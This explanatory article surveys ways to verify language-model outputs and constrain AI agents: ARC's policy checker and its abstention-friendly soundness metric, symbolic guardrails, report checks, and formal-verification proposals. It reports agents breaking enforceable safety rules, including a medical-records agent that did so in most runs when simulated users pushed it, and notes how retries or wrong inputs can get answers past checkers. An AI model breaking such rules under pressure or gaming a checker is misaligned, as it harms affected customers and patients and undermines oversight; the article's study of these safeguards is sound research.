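4. The solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises and the rules. If it does not, the solver gives an example in which the conclusion is false.

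Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with the entrance fee to a park. A pensioner with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that she does not have enough. Pensioners get 40 per cent off the low-season fee of $37.50 but pay a $10 processing fee. The total is $32.50, or $35.75 with 10 per cent tax, so the chatbot seems to be right.

However, the policy also lets visitors pay up to half the fee with credits, which cost 60 cents per dollar. Using credits limits the discount to 25 per cent, so the fee rises to $38.125. The pensioner can cover $15 of this with credits that cost her $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, she spends $35.34 and gets in. The solver found this combination, whereas two Claude models from 2025, acting as judges, had approved the chatbot's wrong answer.

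### What 99 per cent soundness means

ARC's main advertised result is a *soundness* above 99 per cent. Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. In a revised version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues tested 563 answers three times each. Ten of the 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals, so ARC's soundness was 99.4 per cent.

A program that refused every answer would score 100 per cent on this measure. ARC confirmed only 169 of 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9 per cent, and refused the rest. The original version of the paper reported similar figures, with 99.2 per cent soundness and 15.6 per cent of valid answers confirmed.

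An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. They chose it because a company running a chatbot wants to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. A customer who receives an approved answer wants to know how often approved answers are wrong. The last column of the table gives this rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Right approvals | Wrong approvals | Soundness | Valid answers confirmed | Share of approvals that were wrong |
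|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| ARC, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One model judge, with extended reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |

By the customer's standard, ARC's lead over language models acting as judges is small and may be due to chance. Much of its advantage in soundness comes from approving fewer answers. Unlike the judges, ARC lists the rules behind each verdict and lets an auditor rerun the logic.

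The test used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a separate case study of an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. This raised the share of valid answers that ARC confirmed from 25 to 45.5 per cent and reduced the wrong approvals from two to none. The case study used only 62 test cases, and the people correcting the rules had seen some of them as they worked. With no errors in 20 approvals, the true share of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14 per cent.

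The reviewers also found gaps in the policy that no program could fill. Passengers may get a refund if a flight leaves at least five hours late, but the policy doesn't make clear whether those who travelled anyway can claim it. The policy also begins with a broad rule that anyone who misses a flight that operated gets no refund, and lists exceptions much later. ARC had translated the rule and one of its exceptions as two unconditional rules, so it rejected a correct answer about a passenger the airline had denied boarding. Catala, the programming language for statutes, avoids this problem by labelling exceptions.

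When ARC refuses an answer, the chatbot can use the solver's example to revise it. After three rounds on policies from six businesses, the share of answers that ARC approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent. Some of these may be wrong answers that passed after repeated attempts. If a checker passes 10 per cent of wrong answers and attempts are independent, a model that answers wrongly every time has a 27 per cent chance of approval within three attempts.

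### Rules that limit what an agent can do

Actions are simpler to check, because software already describes them in fixed fields. An *AI agent* is a language model that can operate other programs, for example to cancel a plane ticket or change a medical record. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies *symbolic guardrails*, which are ordinary code that blocks an action if it would break a rule. Before an agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer and that the flight has not left.

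The researchers took safety and security requirements from tests of three agents: an airline assistant, a voice assistant for cars and an assistant for medical records. Symbolic guardrails could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 per cent. For 88 of the 93, simple measures were enough, such as checking the values in a command or showing the user a fixed confirmation message.

People had written the requirements for the airline and car assistants, and 86 per cent of those requirements were enforceable. Hong and colleagues generated the medical requirements mainly with language models, and 60 per cent of those were enforceable.

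They then ran the agents with and without guardrails, using GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old. Every agent had the full list of requirements in its instructions.

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
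| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

When simulated users tried to make the medical agent break a rule, it did so in 62 per cent of runs, or 78 per cent when it had to write its own database commands. With guardrails, the number of violations was necessarily zero, because the code blocks every action that breaks a rule it enforces.

The guardrails did not make the agents less useful. The improvements for the car and medical agents were statistically significant, but those for the airline agent could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent receives an error message with the reason and can then try a permitted action, whereas an unguarded agent finishes with the wrong result.

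The remaining 33 requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented information and common sense. One barred the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asked for it. Code cannot reliably recognise every way of asking. It could block compensation until the customer typed the word "compensation", but that is a different rule, and it would fail people who asked in other words.

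A guardrail also depends on the values it receives. The researchers' code checks who owns a ticket by comparing the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent supplies. If the agent supplied the wrong number, the check could approve the wrong cancellation. Taking the number from the customer's login would be safer.

### Checking reports and records

Reports contain both values, which a program can compare exactly, and sentences, which it cannot. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system called HAIMEDA for an expert who writes damage reports on medical devices. Before the language model writes anything, symbolic rules check whether it has enough information. For a description of damage, the expert must have entered the device's category and either its type and serial number or the damage and the party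 concerned. Otherwise, the program does not run the model.

After the model writes a section, one program compares its dates, numbers and identifiers with the source material. Another estimates how similar each sentence is in meaning to the source. Sigloch and Benzmüller tested each check on planted errors in 100 runs.

| Check | Invented content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|
| Required information, before writing | not applicable | 100% |
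| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Full statements | 72% | 65% |

A program can compare two dates exactly, but it first has to find them in the text, which probably explains why it missed 17 per cent of the invented values. Invented statements are harder to find because a false sentence can closely resemble a true one. The table also omits false alarms, which an office would need to know about to estimate how much work the checks would create.

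With HAIMEDA, the expert spent half as long on writing but twice as long on the final review, and his total time fell by 30 per cent. This result comes from one person and six reports, three written with the system and three without.

In November 2026 InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported on six ways of making a language model's output more reliable. Voting among several answers and asking a model to correct itself only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. The article recommends replacing generation with fixed lookups where possible and improving the model's first reading of the data before adding checks. It also recommends tracking yield, the amount of usable output, alongside accuracy.

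### A checker for 100,000 decision letters

Suppose the allowance office uses a model to draft 100,000 decision letters, and 5 per cent of the drafts are wrong. A checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong drafts and rejects 2 per cent of the good ones.

| | Wrong drafts | Good drafts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted by the model | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |
| Refused and sent to staff | 4,500 | 1,900 | 6,400 |
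| Accepted and posted | 500 | 93,100 | 93,600 |

Of the 93,600 posted letters, 500 contain an error, or 0.53 per cent, about a tenth of the original rate. If an officer needs ten minutes per draft, handling the refused drafts takes about 1,070 hours, whereas reading every draft would take about 16,700.

Officers will not correct every wrong draft they receive. If they approve a tenth of the 4,500, another 450 errors reach applicants, almost as many as the checker let through. False alarms also make up a larger share of refusals as the model improves. If only 1 per cent of drafts were wrong, the checker would refuse 900 wrong drafts and 1,980 good ones, so more than two-thirds of its refusals would be false alarms.

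If a second checker with the same rates failed independently of the first, it would reduce the 500 errors to 50 and send about 2,300 more drafts to staff. But the two checkers may miss the same errors. A program that recalculates each award from the form's entries will catch a letter that states 120 instead of 90, but not a letter based on a wrong entry.

A stricter checker is not always better for the office. At the rates from ARC's test, the checker would pass only about 90 of the 5,000 wrong drafts, but also only about 14,200 of the 95,000 good ones. Staff would have to read the other 85,700 or so, and 0.63 per cent of posted letters would contain errors, slightly more than in the first example. Those rates come from unreviewed rules and artificial errors, so a real office might do better.

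### Who checks the specification

Each checker also needs people to review its rules and deal with its refusals. Livshits argues that these people are the weakest part of such systems. He points out that many programmers who use AI to produce code habitually accept every change a model suggests, so they are unlikely to study a formal specification or a doubtful case with care.

One of his examples is Astrogator, which checks programs that set up computers. The user confirms a formal description of what the program should do, written in a language close enough to English for them to read. Astrogator then compares this description with what the code would do. It verified 83 per cent of correct programs and identified 92 per cent of incorrect ones, so the user still has to deal with the correct programs it could not verify.

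Livshits prefers to build limits into generation. In *constrained decoding*, software blocks any next token that would break a fixed constraint, so the model cannot produce forbidden output. Rules about a whole program are hard to enforce this way, because when the program is half-written, the model may still add a missing safety check. He therefore sees more promise in models that generate an entire program at once.

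Better tools can also help reviewers. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool for analysing the rules that control who can use files and services on cloud computers. Administrators often cannot tell whether such rules permit exactly what they intend. The tool works out which requests the rules allow, has a language model simplify the description, and rejects the simpler version if it differs too much from the exact one. On the hardest task in a user study, the share of correct reviews rose from 39 to 93 per cent.

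Reviewing thousands of rules would still be a large task. When ARC's developers ran its translator on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that developers should prove facts about an AI system's effects on the world as well as about its individual outputs. In their design, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions change its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which changes are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it fails. Floridi suggested a similar design, with a verified core for critical functions and less certain generative components around it.

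Researchers have proved that some of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, never give certain kinds of wrong advice. To prove that two aircraft will not collide, they would also need a world model that describes how both aircraft move, how accurate the sensors are and how the other pilot might react.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can describe the physical and social world well enough for such proofs. A proof applies to the symbols in a model, so its conclusion holds in reality only as far as the model is accurate. Even where scientists know the relevant laws, they may be unable to measure the starting conditions in enough detail. Social effects are even harder to describe. For example, whether a decision letter misleads its reader depends on what the reader already believes.

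Supporters reply that an incomplete world model can still be useful. It can allow for a range of possible behaviour, such as every turn the other aircraft can physically make, and the proof can then cover the whole range. Developers can also restrict a system to a narrow task, monitor whether events stay within the model's assumptions, and switch to a simpler backup system if they do not.

This is a good answer for aircraft and industrial machinery, where engineers already work with such models, but it is much weaker for a general assistant. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of AI agents' safety and security, and only seven stated requirements precisely enough to verify. Of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents, just one did, and its rules applied only to particular tasks. Test designers may not have tried very hard to write precise rules, so the result does not prove that such rules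 can't be written. But Dickson's objection concerns effects on the world, which are harder to specify than the actions these tests covered.

Existing systems prove much less than Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses Lean to prove that its procedure for approving an agent's commands follows a formal policy. Approval depends on the system's current state and what the agent has already done. The proof guarantees only that the procedure follows that policy, and it relies on inputs that the developers trust. In the allowance office, such a system could stop an agent from ordering a payment before an officer had approved the claim, but it could not establish whether the 7,000 in the woman's account was really for her mother's roof.
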